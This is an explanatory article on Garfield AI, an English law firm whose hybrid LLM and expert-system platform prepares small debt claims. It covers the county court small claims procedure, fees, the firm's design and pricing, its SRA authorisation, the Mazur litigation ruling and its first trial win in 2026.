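# Garfield AI's 2026 trial win: the first court case won by an AI law firm

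## How a small debt claim works in England

In May 2026 Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, won a claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court in London. Garfield AI, an English law firm whose software does most of its work, prepared her case from the first formal demand to the file of documents for the trial. Dominic Li, a human barrister, argued it in court.

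Garfield says the case was the first anywhere to be won in court with the support of a regulated AI lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The case was on the small claims track, the simplified county court procedure for most money claims up to £10,000 in England and Wales. A claimant does nearly everything in writing before the hearing, and a winner recovers little or nothing of its legal fees. Claimants therefore have a lot of drafting to do that is hardly worth paying a lawyer for, and Garfield built its business on that work.

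### The small claims track

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the chapter of the civil court rules on small claims, the limit is £10,000 for an ordinary money claim and lower for some personal injury claims and for tenants' claims about repairs. The judge can grant the same final remedies as in a larger case, but the procedure is simpler and the rules on costs are much stricter.

Most defended cases in the county court take this route. The *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, a handbook for judges, describes it as designed to help the public bring claims without lawyers. Legal aid has never covered it. People who run their own cases are called litigants in person, and the handbook lists many mistakes they tend to make.

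Few claims reach a contested hearing like Taquidir's. County courts received 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, a quarterly record, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). For the same three months, the Law Gazette (2026) reports 368,000 judgments, of which 94% were default judgments, made when the defendant fails to respond. Defendants fought 82,000 claims, and 12,000 went to trial. These figures include claims too large for the small claims track.

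### From unpaid invoice to judgment

A creditor with an unpaid invoice normally begins with a **letter before claim**, a formal demand sent before court proceedings. Legal Choices' public guide, *Check if you can make a small claim*, says the letter should include the sender's name and address, a summary of what went wrong, what the recipient should do about it, and the sum claimed, with the calculation behind it. The letter also sets a deadline, usually 14 days, and warns that court proceedings will follow. The judge will probably read it, because the court's standard instructions ask the parties to include the letter and the reply among their documents for the hearing.

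If the money does not arrive, the creditor fills in a **claim form** and pays a fee, and the defendant receives the claim. Since 28 July 2025, claimants have had to use one of two online services for eligible money claims, according to the Law Society's *What's changing* (2025). Paper forms remain for other claims, such as those against three or more people or for a sum the claimant cannot yet work out. The form gives the names of the parties and the amount claimed. The **particulars of claim** explain why the defendant owes the money, including what the two sides agreed, what the claimant did, and what the defendant has failed to pay. The claimant also signs a statement of truth, which declares that the facts in the document are true.

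The *Equal Treatment Bench Book* lists several mistakes that laypeople make when filling in a claim form. They may describe what happened clearly but not identify the legal basis for their claim, or they may leave out the most important points. Some confuse the statement of truth with a witness statement and think they must attach all their evidence to it. Others think that once their form is automatically accepted, the court has accepted their claim and they have met any time limit. A claimant who leaves the amount blank on the paper form also faces a fee of £10,000, according to the government's guide *Make a court claim for money*.

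The defendant must respond by a set date. If they don't, the claimant can ask for judgment straight away. A defendant who disagrees files a **defence**, which answers the particulars, and may add a **counterclaim**, a claim against the claimant in the same proceedings. Citizens Advice's *Making a small claim* recommends checking each fact behind a counterclaim, noting every disagreement and looking for evidence that proves the other side wrong. A claimant who loses is out of pocket for the debt and the court fees, and if there is a counterclaim, she may also end up owing money to the customer who never paid her. According to the judges' handbook, litigants in person lack emotional distance from their case. An allegation of bad work is likely to make it even harder for them to stay detached.

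When the defendant disputes the claim, the court sends a **directions questionnaire**. It asks for practical information, such as the number of witnesses and the dates when people cannot attend. The court uses the answers to assign the claim to a track and to give directions, which are orders about what each side must do and by when. A layperson may mistake the questionnaire for a second chance to argue the case.

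The next step is **mediation**, in which an impartial person helps the two sides look for an agreement. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE Small Claims Track Automatic Referral to Mediation Pilot*, a scheme that runs until 6 April 2027, the court refers claims for a specified sum to mediation once all parties have filed their questionnaires. In the newer online service, the referral comes after the claimant has seen the defence and confirmed that they want to continue. A mediator from the court service speaks to each side separately by phone, free of charge, in an appointment of up to an hour. An agreement made on that call is legally binding, even if it is only spoken. If the talks fail, neither side may mention them in court. If a party misses the appointment, the judge can throw out its case or make it pay all the court costs even if it wins.

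If the parties don't settle, they prepare for a hearing. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* sets out standard directions that require each side to deliver copies of every document it relies on to the court and the opponent at least 14 days beforehand, and to bring the originals to the hearing. In a contract dispute, these documents would include any written contract, estimates and invoices. Even a plain order like this can confuse a litigant in person. The handbook gives the example of an instruction to send something "to the respondents", which can leave a litigant unsure who the respondents are, whether their solicitor counts, whether the court needs a copy and whether email is acceptable.

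A **witness statement** is a signed written account of what a witness says happened. On the small claims track, the judge decides whether to order statements, taking into account the amount in dispute and whether the parties have lawyers. Such an order also covers the parties' own evidence, so a freelancer who did the work and sent the invoice needs a statement of her own. If she does not produce one, the judge may disregard her evidence.

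The **trial bundle** is a single ordered file of all these papers, so the judge and both sides can find the same document at the same time. It is now usually a large PDF with a bookmark for each document, as the guide *How to create a final hearing bundle* explains. The judges' handbook suggests that if only one side has a lawyer, the court might ask that side to prepare the bundle.

Small claims took 41 weeks to reach trial in the second quarter of 2026, the Law Gazette reports. The hearing is informal. A district judge normally presides, and the strict rules of evidence do not apply. The judge may question witnesses first or cut short cross-examination, in which each side tests the other's witnesses by questioning them. Parties may speak for themselves, send a lawyer or bring a lay representative. Laypeople still struggle with hearings, particularly with cross-examination. A claimant who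 neither attends nor gives seven days' written notice can lose the claim without a decision on its merits.

Judges can already decide a small claim from the written documents alone, without a hearing, if all the parties agree. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's draft *Part 27* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, would remove the need for agreement. Parties could still object up to seven days before the decision date, and the judge would then have to reconsider whether the claim is suitable for a decision without a hearing.

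The judge must give reasons with the **judgment**, usually aloud at the end of the hearing, and the loser has 21 days to appeal. If the debtor does not pay as ordered, the claimant must apply for **enforcement** and pay another fee. The claimant can ask for bailiffs, deductions from the debtor's wages, money from the debtor's bank account or a charge on the debtor's property. The fee for each of the last three rose to £139 on 13 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees*. County court bailiffs handle only debts of £5,000 or less, so a claimant who wants bailiffs to collect £7,000 must use the High Court, where the writ costs £82.

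### Court fees and the costs rule

The claimant pays one fee to start the claim and another for the hearing. The fees in the table come from the official list, *Civil court fees (EX50)*. Court fee increases in July 2026 did not change either fee (New Law Journal, 2026).

| Amount claimed | Fee to start the claim | Hearing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £300 | £35 | £27 | £62 |
| £300.01 to £500 | £50 | £59 | £109 |
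| £500.01 to £1,000 | £70 | £85 | £155 |
| £1,000.01 to £1,500 | £80 | £123 | £203 |
| £1,500.01 to £3,000 | £115 | £181 | £296 |
| £3,000.01 to £5,000 | £205 | £346 | £551 |
| £5,000.01 to £10,000 | £455 | £346 | £801 |

People on low incomes can apply for help with both fees. A claimant who misses the deadline for the hearing fee loses the claim immediately and has to pay to apply to revive it.

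The fee to start a claim depends on the debt plus interest, so interest can push a claim into a higher fee band. For most debts the interest rate is 8% a year, though separate rules cover late payment between businesses. At 8%, a debt of £4,900 grows by about £1.07 a day. After 94 days it passes £5,000, and the fee rises from £205 to £455.

A winner can usually get the court fees back from the loser. In most English litigation the loser also pays a large part of the winner's legal bill, but rule 27.14 of the Ministry of Justice's small claims rules forbids this, with a few exceptions. The loser may have to pay a small fixed sum for the work of issuing the claim, reasonable travel costs, up to £95 a day for each person's lost earnings and up to £750 for an expert. The judge can order a party to pay more only if that party has behaved unreasonably, and turning down a settlement offer is not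 unreasonable by itself.

The loser of a small claim does not normally have to pay for the winner's lawyers. A creditor who pays a solicitor £1,500 to recover a £3,000 invoice therefore ends up with only about half of it, even if she wins the full amount. The same rule makes it fairly safe to bring a claim without a lawyer, because she will not normally have to pay for her opponent's lawyers if she loses.

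### Solicitors, barristers and reserved work

England has two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors usually prepare a case by advising the client, writing the letters, gathering the evidence and dealing with the court. Barristers usually argue it at the hearing, and solicitors often choose and instruct them for the client. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises and disciplines solicitors and their firms. The Legal Services Board supervises all the legal regulators, including the SRA.

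Much legal work, such as giving legal advice, can be done by anyone without a licence. But the *Legal Services Act 2007* reserves six activities for authorised people and firms, and two of them matter in a debt claim. The right of audience is the right to address a court and question witnesses. The Act defines the conduct of litigation as issuing court proceedings; commencing, prosecuting and defending them; and performing "ancillary functions" such as formally entering an appearance. Doing reserved work without authorisation or an exemption is a crime, as the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* explains. People who run their own cases are exempt.

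The law reserves this work to authorised lawyers so that whoever does it is accountable. They must act with independence and integrity, maintain proper standards, serve the client's best interests and respect their duty to the court. An unauthorised person who takes on a litigant's case does not owe those duties.

Until March 2026, it was unclear how much of the work a lawyer must do personally. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) traces the dispute to a law firm's claim for unpaid fees, in which a man without a practising certificate had signed the particulars. A High Court judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The Court of Appeal rejected that distinction in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). Staff may carry out any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised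 lawyer who supervises them properly and remains responsible for the result. For routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough supervision. Coupland's *Mazur* (2026) confirms that nobody took the case further, so the ruling stands.

Issuing a claim and formally serving documents such as the particulars count as conducting litigation, but the Court of Appeal did not settle exactly which other acts do. The judges thought it unlikely that the definition covers work before proceedings, legal advice, letters to the other side, gathering evidence or instructing a barrister, though they heard no real argument on the point. On that view, most of the work in a small claim needs no authorisation. The court also confirmed that litigants in person may not delegate the conduct of their case to an unauthorised third party. A company could therefore sell software that drafts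 a letter before claim without a licence, but it needs authorisation to take charge of issuing and serving claims for its customers.

### Language models and expert systems

Software can draft legal documents using an expert system or a large language model (LLM). An expert system follows rules written by people, so the same input always gives the same output. Rules work well for finding a fee band or a filing deadline, but badly for interpreting a rambling chain of emails about what somebody agreed to pay. An LLM is an AI system, trained on text, that processes and generates text by predicting likely words. It can handle the emails, but it sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact.

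The best-known hallucinations in legal work are invented court cases. *The case of the fake cases*, by the law firm Leathes Prior, describes an appeal in which the claimant's written argument relied on *Irani v Dutchy Farm Kennels*. The citation looked official, but no copy of the case was ever found because it did not exist.

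## How Garfield's software prepares a claim

Garfield's platform combines an LLM with an expert system. The LLM extracts facts such as dates and sums from the documents a client uploads and drafts some of the text. The expert system holds the rules, deadlines and document formats, and controls which steps can come next. The founders chose this design largely to limit hallucinations. The design suits small debt claims because they follow a fixed procedure and rarely raise difficult law.

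### The founders

Philip Young was a commercial litigator in London for 25 years. He spent eight of them at the global firm Baker McKenzie and later co-founded the disputes firm Cooke, Young & Keidan. He had also programmed since childhood. In the podcast interview *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (The Geek in Review, 2025), he recalls leaving his partnership and taking a three-month road trip across the United States, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the much stronger GPT-4 followed in spring 2023, Young decided to build something with it.

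Young got the idea of handling debt claims from his brother-in-law, Andy King, a self-employed plumber near Sheffield. Some of King's customers did not pay, and Young used to help him through the small claims process. In *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, King told Legal Futures that he usually had to write off such debts. He said many customers know this and "use it to get free labour and goods".

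Young then recruited Daniel Long, a physicist who had worked at start-ups and was planning a doctorate on computing with light. In Litigating AI's *Daniel Long*, an episode of Garfield's podcast, the two say they started in a coffee shop with a large flowchart of the routes a small debt claim can take. Young wrote much of the early code and numbered its paragraphs like a legal document, which the professional programmers had to undo. They spent about two years building and testing the platform before the first users arrived in March 2025. Young told the Law Gazette that the name Garfield started as a joke and that nobody could think of a better one.

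When the founders applied for a government grant, one assessor called the project revolutionary and another saw nothing new in it. Both had a point. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) notes that DoNotPay, an American company, offered cheap online help with small claims as early as 2018, and that many law firms already used AI in client work. Unlike DoNotPay and similar services, Garfield had a solicitor who took responsibility for what the software produced.

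### The hybrid design

Most public information about the design comes from the founders. At launch they would say only that it was a hybrid of AI and an expert system (Legal IT Insider, *Garfield.Law*). They have since said much more in their own podcast and in an August 2025 interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*.

When a client uploads a document or types a message, several LLMs run in parallel. Each works out how one part of the claim should change. For example, an LLM may find a company number on an invoice and enter it as the client's company number. The platform then shows the client what it has entered and where the information came from, so the client can correct any mistakes.

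Once the facts are in a structured form, ordinary program code checks them. It blocks the claim if the debt is over £10,000 or the legal time limit has passed, however much the client argues. Long says the team deliberately does not ask an LLM whether a claim looks valid, because LLMs tend to please the user more than a person would. A creditor who is sure they are right could probably persuade one to agree, he says.

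The expert system also makes sure the client waits the required time between steps and sees only the options available at each stage. It formats documents as the court requires and sends them by email, by post or through a link to the court. Long says this half of the platform takes most of the team's time because it has to work every time.

This division of labour reduces hallucination by giving the LLM smaller questions. An LLM asked to write a whole claim can invent a contract term, a deadline or a court case, and a layperson may not notice. If it is asked only when a particular invoice fell due, there is one right answer, and the client can check it against the invoice. A wrong answer still does some damage, but it cannot make the platform skip the letter before claim or file the case early, because the LLM does not control the order of the steps. Long compares this to software engineering,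 where programmers test code written by an LLM before they use it. Legal drafting has no such tests, so the team had to break the work into pieces that a person or software can check.

Long says the team spends more time testing the platform than building it. Besides standard software tests, the team runs conversations in which an LLM simulates a user, who may or may not have a small debt to recover. The team then checks whether the platform classified the user correctly and where the conversation went wrong. Simulated users may be easier to understand than real ones, which would make the results look too good. But Long reports that after the launch most real users wrote to the platform much as the team had, though a few sent formal letters.

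The code treats each stage of a claim as a separate module that lists the actions possible at that point. Long's first version was one large block of if-then rules, which soon became unmanageable. With modules, the team can insert a new stage without rewriting the rest, and Young hopes to reuse many of the modules for other small claims, such as those over housing repairs. Long sees little benefit in handing the rules over to an LLM as models improve. He thinks this would save the team from writing the rules down once, but make them run less efficiently every time.

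### One invoice from upload to trial

Suppose a self-employed joiner fits shelves for a company that runs a bookshop. He sends the company an invoice for £2,920, due on 4 March 2026. Their written contract sets interest on late payments at 10% a year, or 80p a day on this invoice. The company does not pay.

**Upload.** The joiner opens an account and goes through the identity and money-laundering checks that all law firms must make. He then uploads the invoice and the contract. If he keeps his accounts in Xero, a bookkeeping program, he can connect it instead. According to Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the firm's entry in the Xero app store, the platform can then read his overdue invoices and customers' contact details and start many claims at once.

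The platform first checks that the debt is within the £10,000 limit for small claims, and his is well below it. The time limit for a claim on an ordinary contract is six years, so he has until March 2032. It would be 12 years for a contract made as a deed, a more formal type of document. The platform also looks for anything else that would rule out a small claim, such as a clause sending disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. It rejects other kinds of claim, though some clients have tried to bring them.

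Because the debtor is a company, the platform looks it up at Companies House, the public register, and uses its latest accounts to estimate whether it can pay. This could save the joiner from spending court fees on a judgment against a company with no money. The estimate is rough because filed accounts can be more than a year out of date.

**Chaser.** The joiner can start with a "polite chaser", a friendly reminder, or go straight to a letter before claim. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports that doctors who use Garfield to collect unpaid bills from patients always send the reminder first. The joiner also sends one first and gets no reply.

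**Letter before claim.** The platform drafts the formal demand, which makes clear that Garfield is an AI service. The joiner can have it sent by email or post, or download it and send it himself. He can put it on Garfield's letterhead, his own, or a plain page headed with his name and address. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young advises against the plain page because he thinks a letter from a business or a regulated law firm has more effect.

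**Reply to the debtor.** The bookshop writes back that two of the shelves are crooked. The platform prompts the joiner for any evidence it needs to assess the complaint, such as photographs or earlier messages, and drafts a reply. It uses the LLM for this step because nobody could write rules in advance for every excuse a debtor might give.

On 8 May the bookshop's payment is 65 days late. Interest has reached £52, so the claim is for £2,972. The platform drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, and sends them to the court electronically once the joiner has approved them and paid.

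Young says the platform can send claim forms and other documents to the county court, and receive data back, through the court's API, a link between the two computer systems. According to the Xero listing, the route to a judgment is Money Claim Online, a government claims service. Long would like the courts to focus on simple links like the API and let private companies compete over the websites people use.

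What happens next depends on the bookshop:

- If it pays, the claim is over.
- If it does not respond, the platform applies for a default judgment. When the judgment arrives, the platform prepares a letter telling the bookshop about it and asking for the money.
- If it admits the debt but asks for more time, the platform takes the joiner through the decision on whether to accept.
- If it defends the claim, the platform helps him answer the defence, exchange documents and prepare for the telephone mediation. It also deals with counterclaims, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm*.

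If mediation fails, the platform assembles the trial bundle and writes a skeleton argument, a short outline of the joiner's case for the judge. It also gives the joiner a page of advice for people who have never been to court, which covers wearing a suit, arriving on time and addressing the judge correctly.

The platform helps with a claim only up to the hearing. Young told The Geek in Review that he does not want AI to argue anything but tiny claims, because clients need a person with them in court. In May 2025 the platform did not help with enforcement either, so a joiner who won but still had not been paid would have had to apply for bailiffs himself. Young planned to add enforcement.

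Law firms can use the same process for their own clients. They put their letterhead on the documents and send most of them out themselves, so the debtor may never see Garfield's name. The platform still sends the claim form and particulars directly to the court.

### What the client approves

The joiner has to approve every step before the platform takes it. He first confirms the facts, then reads each document and agrees to send it. The SRA therefore describes the platform as "not autonomous". Young compares the process to a law firm sending a draft to its client, since the client supplies the facts and the firm the procedure. A lawyer at Garfield also checks documents that an LLM has drafted, as Thomas reports in *UK’s SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* (2026).

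Client approval works well for checking facts the client knows. The joiner will notice if a letter names the wrong bookshop or demands the wrong amount, such as £9,220. He is much less likely to notice that the particulars leave out a legal point, because he came to Garfield for help with the law.

He may also miss small errors that look plausible. Suppose his invoice gives the due date as 04/03/2026, and an LLM trained on a lot of American text reads this as 3 April. The expert system would apply the right formula to the wrong date, and the claim would be £24 too low. A mistake in the formula would be worse, because it would affect every client whose claim relied on it. Taquidir's barrister found that the interest in her claim was wrong and had Garfield correct it, according to *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek).

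The platform also cannot account for facts the client leaves out. If the joiner does not mention that he promised to come back and fix the crooked shelves, his letter will give a misleading account of the dispute, even though the invoice details are correct. A human solicitor could be misled in the same way, but might think to ask about problems with the work, having seen similar disputes before.

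Written rules also have gaps. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an AI working group at the International Bar Association, told Thomas that a system relying on coded rules may fail to recognise that a client's situation falls under an exception nobody wrote into them. Lund was discussing LawFairy, another English firm, which uses such rules for immigration advice. The risk is smaller for unpaid invoices, where most cases are similar, but a very unusual contract could still cause problems.

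### Why the platform may not suggest case law

English judges follow earlier decisions, so lawyers usually support a legal argument by citing them. Garfield's platform is not allowed to suggest case law. The SRA calls case law a high-risk area for LLMs, and the Law Gazette reports that the regulator made the ban a condition of approval. The founders also present it as their own design choice, telling 中国新闻周刊 that most arguments over small debts are about facts.

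In the joiner's case, the judge would need to decide what the two sides agreed and whether the shelves are straight. Past cases would add little, so the joiner loses almost nothing under the ban, and it protects him against fake ones. He would lose more if the bookshop's lawyer raised a point of law, such as that the person who ordered the shelves had no authority to bind the company, because he would then have to find the relevant cases himself or pay a lawyer to do it. The ban doesn't prevent invented facts, so the platform shows the client what it has extracted.

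The chatbot is just as limited in conversation. After Garfield announced its trial win in June 2026, the Law Gazette tried to get the chatbot to answer its regular "Lawyer in the news" questionnaire. When asked why it had become a lawyer, it answered, "I should clarify that I am not a lawyer." It added that it could not give legal advice and that anyone who wanted some should instruct a solicitor. When asked about the case and its career highs and lows, it said it did not know the answer. Garfield's support staff then politely contacted the journalist, who later found that the account was no longer active.

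The founders intended the chatbot to refuse to chat. Long calls it "a bit myopic" because it always steers the conversation back to small debts. The first answer is more awkward for Garfield, because the software told a user to find a solicitor while the firm was promoting the win as the first for a "regulated AI lawyer".

### Prices

At launch in May 2025, Garfield charged £2 for a chaser letter and £7.50 for a letter before claim. Filing a claim cost £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*. The July 2026 Xero listing gives the same prices for the two letters, excluding VAT. Later documents cost more, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that none in Taquidir's case cost over £100.

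At the launch prices, the joiner would pay Garfield £59.50, before any VAT, for the chaser, the letter and the filing. The court would charge him another £115 to start the claim.

Clients pay for each step as they reach it. Garfield does not charge a subscription or take a share of the money. Jenifer Swallow, a former head of the government-backed body LawtechUK, told Legal IT Insider that this pricing was the most interesting thing about the firm. She said that even conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes, has no such price list, although its customers are very sensitive to cost. Long thinks AI will push other firms the same way, because a firm that bills by the hour loses income when software shortens the work.

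Young says Garfield sets its fees, where it can, at or below the amount the court lets a winner recover for the same step, so a successful client should recover most of the fees if the debtor can pay. The Xero listing goes further, describing the fees as recoverable "if you win". Young's account is safer to rely on, because on the small claims track the loser normally pays only a small fixed sum towards the work of issuing the claim.

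### How many people have used it

By summer 2025, Garfield's clients ranged from sole traders to large companies, and included accountants and medical consultants. More than a dozen law firms had signed up, and 60% of the law firm users were chasing their own unpaid bills rather than debts owed to their clients.

The firm's favourite example is Mayer Brown, a transport consultancy, which recovered about £7,000 after a single £7.50 letter and less than five minutes of work, according to Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*. Young said the client had expected the debt to be difficult to recover. One case doesn't show how often a letter works this well, or whether the consultancy would have got the same result by sending its own letter for free.

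In June 2026, Garfield said that users had started more than 600 claims, for sums from about £30 to £10,000, and that it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures. That is roughly £830 for each claim started. It is unclear how much of the money reached clients, since a debt can be resolved by a settlement for less than the full amount.

By August the number of claims had grown to about 700, 中国新闻周刊 reports. Most ended in payment or a settlement before reaching court. Debtors defended about 1% of them, or around seven, and only Taquidir's went to trial. These figures, all from the firm, suggest that the platform has written many letters but answered very few defences, which is the part of a claim where a layperson most needs help.

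## How the regulator approved an AI law firm

Garfield's platform files claims for clients, which is reserved work, so the company applied to the SRA to become a law firm. Once approved, a firm must follow the SRA's rules in all its legal work, including work that an unregulated company could do, such as sending a £2 reminder.

### What the SRA asked for

The SRA judged Garfield under the rules that apply to every law firm. According to the SRA's guide *Effective supervision*, someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years must supervise the regulated work. A firm also needs a system for supervising clients' cases, controls to make sure staff follow the rules, and a compliance officer who takes all reasonable steps to see that they do. It must keep clients' affairs confidential and carry a minimum level of insurance.

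Young had been a solicitor since 1999, so he easily met the experience requirement. Other rules fit Garfield less well because they were written for firms where people do the work. For example, a firm must keep its employees' legal knowledge up to date, and supervisors are supposed to talk to the people they supervise.

Before approving the firm, the SRA went through the firm's processes with its owners to find out how they would check the quality of the work, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. A conflict would arise if, for example, a joiner and a bookshop both signed up to claim against each other. A solicitor in a small office would probably notice this, but a platform that accepts clients automatically has to check for it.

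The SRA banned the use of case law to limit hallucinations, required the client's approval for every step, and asked for closer oversight of claims during the launch. Young told Legal Futures that he would let users in gradually and check every document the platform produced. Once he was confident in the results, he planned to check only a sample, chosen according to risk.

中国新闻周刊 reports that the SRA also vetted all of Garfield's investors to make sure that none of them would push the firm to take on cases too fast for profit. This is a risk because Garfield earns only a few pounds from most letters and needs a lot of them.

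The safeguards the SRA asked for are public, but its announcement does not set a maximum error rate. Young said the firm could "track mathematically" the quality of its results, but gave no figure.

### When the approval came and how long it took

The SRA announced its decision on 6 May 2025, according to the law firm Dechert and the Law Society of Scotland. It had approved Garfield AI slightly earlier, in April or the first days of May, since the Law Gazette says the Financial Times apparently had the story over the preceding bank holiday weekend. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) gives the date as June 2025, which is too late.

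Accounts differ more widely on how long the process took. In May 2025 Young told Legal Futures and the Law Gazette that it had taken eight months. He called it "very exhaustive" and said the SRA had put him "through a grilling". In August 2026 中国新闻周刊 reported that approval had taken 18 months, compared with a few weeks for an ordinary firm.

Counting back from the announcement, an eight-month process would have begun in September 2024 and an 18-month process in November 2023, when the founders had been building the platform for less than a year. The longer figure may include conversations before the formal application, but neither Young nor the magazine explains the difference. Eight months is the better figure for the application itself, because Young gave it to two publications just after the process ended.

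### Why the SRA said yes

Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, said many people and small businesses struggled to get legal help, so "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge on innovations". He thought AI could make legal services better, cheaper and easier to use. He called the risks of an AI-driven firm "novel" and promised to monitor this one closely, since he expected many more to follow.

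Another reason for the SRA's approval, according to 中国新闻周刊, was that people were already taking their disputes to ChatGPT and similar tools, which no legal regulator supervises. A wrong answer can do serious damage once a case is in court, and badly prepared litigants make more work for judges. A regulated service might draw some of these people away from general chatbots. Young argued that defendants would benefit too, because they would receive properly presented claims.

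Some senior judges were enthusiastic. In 2024 Lord Justice Birss, then deputy head of civil justice, described the kind of technology Garfield had demonstrated as "absolutely at the core of what we can do for access to justice".

Lawyers who spoke to Thomas in April 2026 were more cautious about what the approval meant. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology committee, said the SRA was allowing AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law" and was not endorsing AI as a general replacement for lawyers. Sönke Lund saw a bigger change because, in his view, the SRA no longer assumes that a client must have a human lawyer as an intermediary.

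Young would go further than the SRA has. He told Thomas that lawyers at Garfield rarely need to correct the platform's work, and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Rare corrections could mean that the drafts are good, or that the person checking them has got used to good drafts and reads them less carefully.

### Who answers for a mistake

Named solicitors at Garfield are responsible for everything the platform produces and for anything that goes wrong. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to the profession, gives the legal reason: "AI has no separate legal personality". If an LLM misreads the due date on an invoice, the solicitor is as responsible as if they had typed the wrong date themselves.

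In practice, this responsibility falls mostly on Young. In May 2025, Legal Futures reported that the team had around 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, while the Law Gazette called Garfield a "five-employee startup". By August 2026, Young was the firm's only lawyer, according to 中国新闻周刊.

An unhappy client complains to the firm first. If that fails, an individual or a very small business can go to the Legal Ombudsman, a free scheme that can order a law firm to pay compensation. A larger company would have to sue Garfield for negligence. The firm must carry insurance so that it can pay if it loses such a case. The SRA can also discipline the firm and its solicitors. In July 2026 it began consulting on extra rules to keep clients better informed when they need to complain, according to the SRA's *Latest news releases and statements* (2026).

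The free route matters most for small debts. A client is unlikely to sue a law firm for claiming £24 too little in interest, and most would never notice. If the same mistake affects hundreds of claims, only the firm could see the pattern.

A fictional case in the SRA's supervision guide shows how this can happen even without AI. A conveyancing firm gives six paralegals a detailed template for advising buyers on a developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template or reads the new leases, and the partner in charge never checks a sample. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years before complaints lead to an investigation and a £15,000 fine. A faulty rule in Garfield's expert system could go unnoticed in a similar way, because every document would look correct and match the others.

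Lund doubts that complaints systems are ready for disputes "where no individual lawyer exercised judgement on the matter in question", a concern he raised about firms that deliver their services entirely through technology. A human solicitor facing a complaint can explain what she knew and why she chose one course over another, and the person deciding the complaint can consider whether a competent solicitor would have done the same. If software made the choice, there may be nobody who can explain it.

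The severity of the problem depends on the software. A firm can rerun an expert system with the same facts and find the rule that caused the mistake. An LLM may give a different answer the second time, so the firm needs a record of the original output. Garfield also has a solicitor check the documents its LLMs draft, so a client has someone to hold to account. If the firm starts checking only a sample, Lund's objection will apply to every document outside it.

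### Mazur and software that issues claims

Four months after the SRA's announcement, the High Court's ruling in the Mazur case raised doubts about whether Garfield's way of working was lawful. The case was a dispute over particulars of claim signed by a man without a practising certificate. He worked for Goldsmith Bowers, which had issued the claim online against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for another law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys, as Taylor Wessing recounts.

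On 16 September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. The ruling "sent shockwaves through the legal profession", according to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, because it suggested that ordinary delegation in law firms might be a crime. The SRA and the Law Society had both argued for this strict reading. The SRA had applied it to an experienced employee, after already approving Garfield AI, whose software prepares and files claims.

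Young said the ruling would not affect Garfield. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he argued that the software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a solicitor, then Young himself, checked every document before it went out. Most of the firm's work also came before court proceedings, since 70% to 80% of letters before claim usually led to payment or some other resolution. Several firms that handle large volumes of claims had approached him about using Garfield to stay in business, which he saw as an opportunity.

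The argument that software is not a person is weak on its own. It means that the software cannot commit the offence, but somebody must still be conducting the litigation, and the law requires that person to be authorised. Young's second argument is better because it identifies that person.

The Law Society was less confident than Young. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* describes a passage on AI that the Law Society added to its guidance on the ruling. The Law Society wrote that it "remains unresolved" whether AI may make key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them. It said Parliament had not had such software in mind in 2007 and nobody could be certain what a court would decide, and it asked the SRA for urgent guidance. The law firm CMS also saw a risk that unauthorised staff, or software acting as their proxy, would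 make decisions that a solicitor should make.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026, in a judgment written by Birss, the judge who had praised Garfield's technology. Cases as far back as 1883 recognised that solicitors delegated litigation work to unqualified staff, and the court held that the 2007 Act had not changed this. In its summary, the court divided the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" into two parts. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them.

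This reading allows Garfield's platform to draft and file a claim while the solicitor carries on the litigation, provided that he actually directs and controls the work. But the case was about delegating to people rather than software, and the court left the details of proper supervision to the regulators.

In the Law Gazette in May 2026, Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, described the remaining difficulty. If a system picks the next step in a case, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, and a solicitor gives it only a nominal review, the solicitor may be "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere". Datoo compared such a lawyer to a fuse, which burns out when something goes wrong but does not direct the current.

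Garfield's platform does much the same. The client approves each step, but that does not answer Datoo's point, because an authorised solicitor has to be in control.

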